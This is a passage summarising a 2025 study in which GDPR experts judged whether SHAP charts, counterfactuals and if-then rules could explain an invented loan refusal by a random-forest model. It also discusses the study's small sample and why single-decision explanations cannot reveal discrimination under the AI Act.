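In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on the GDPR to assess explanations of an invented loan refusal. Nine completed a questionnaire and the researchers interviewed six. The lending model was a random forest. Every participant saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the refusal: a SHAP chart, a pair of counterfactuals, or if-then rules.

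The experts found the whole-model chart unhelpful, and one said that a customer would need training to read it. They were evenly split on whether the single-decision SHAP chart would help a customer contest the refusal. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help, although most thought an average customer would find them unclear. Several wanted plain text instead of charts. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

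Only six people assessed the counterfactuals and four the rules, so the small majority could reflect one or two opinions. The researchers also did not test a readable model, and they designed the study before the Court's ruling, which might have made the experts more favourable to counterfactuals.

The clearest finding was that customers could not use either the SHAP charts or the counterfactuals to check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought the counterfactuals would please customers but saw no way to use them to assess discrimination. Any explanation of a single decision has this limit, because discrimination often shows only when someone compares many applicants. Under the amended AI Act, national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, but they can make that comparison only if the lender kept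 results for each group.
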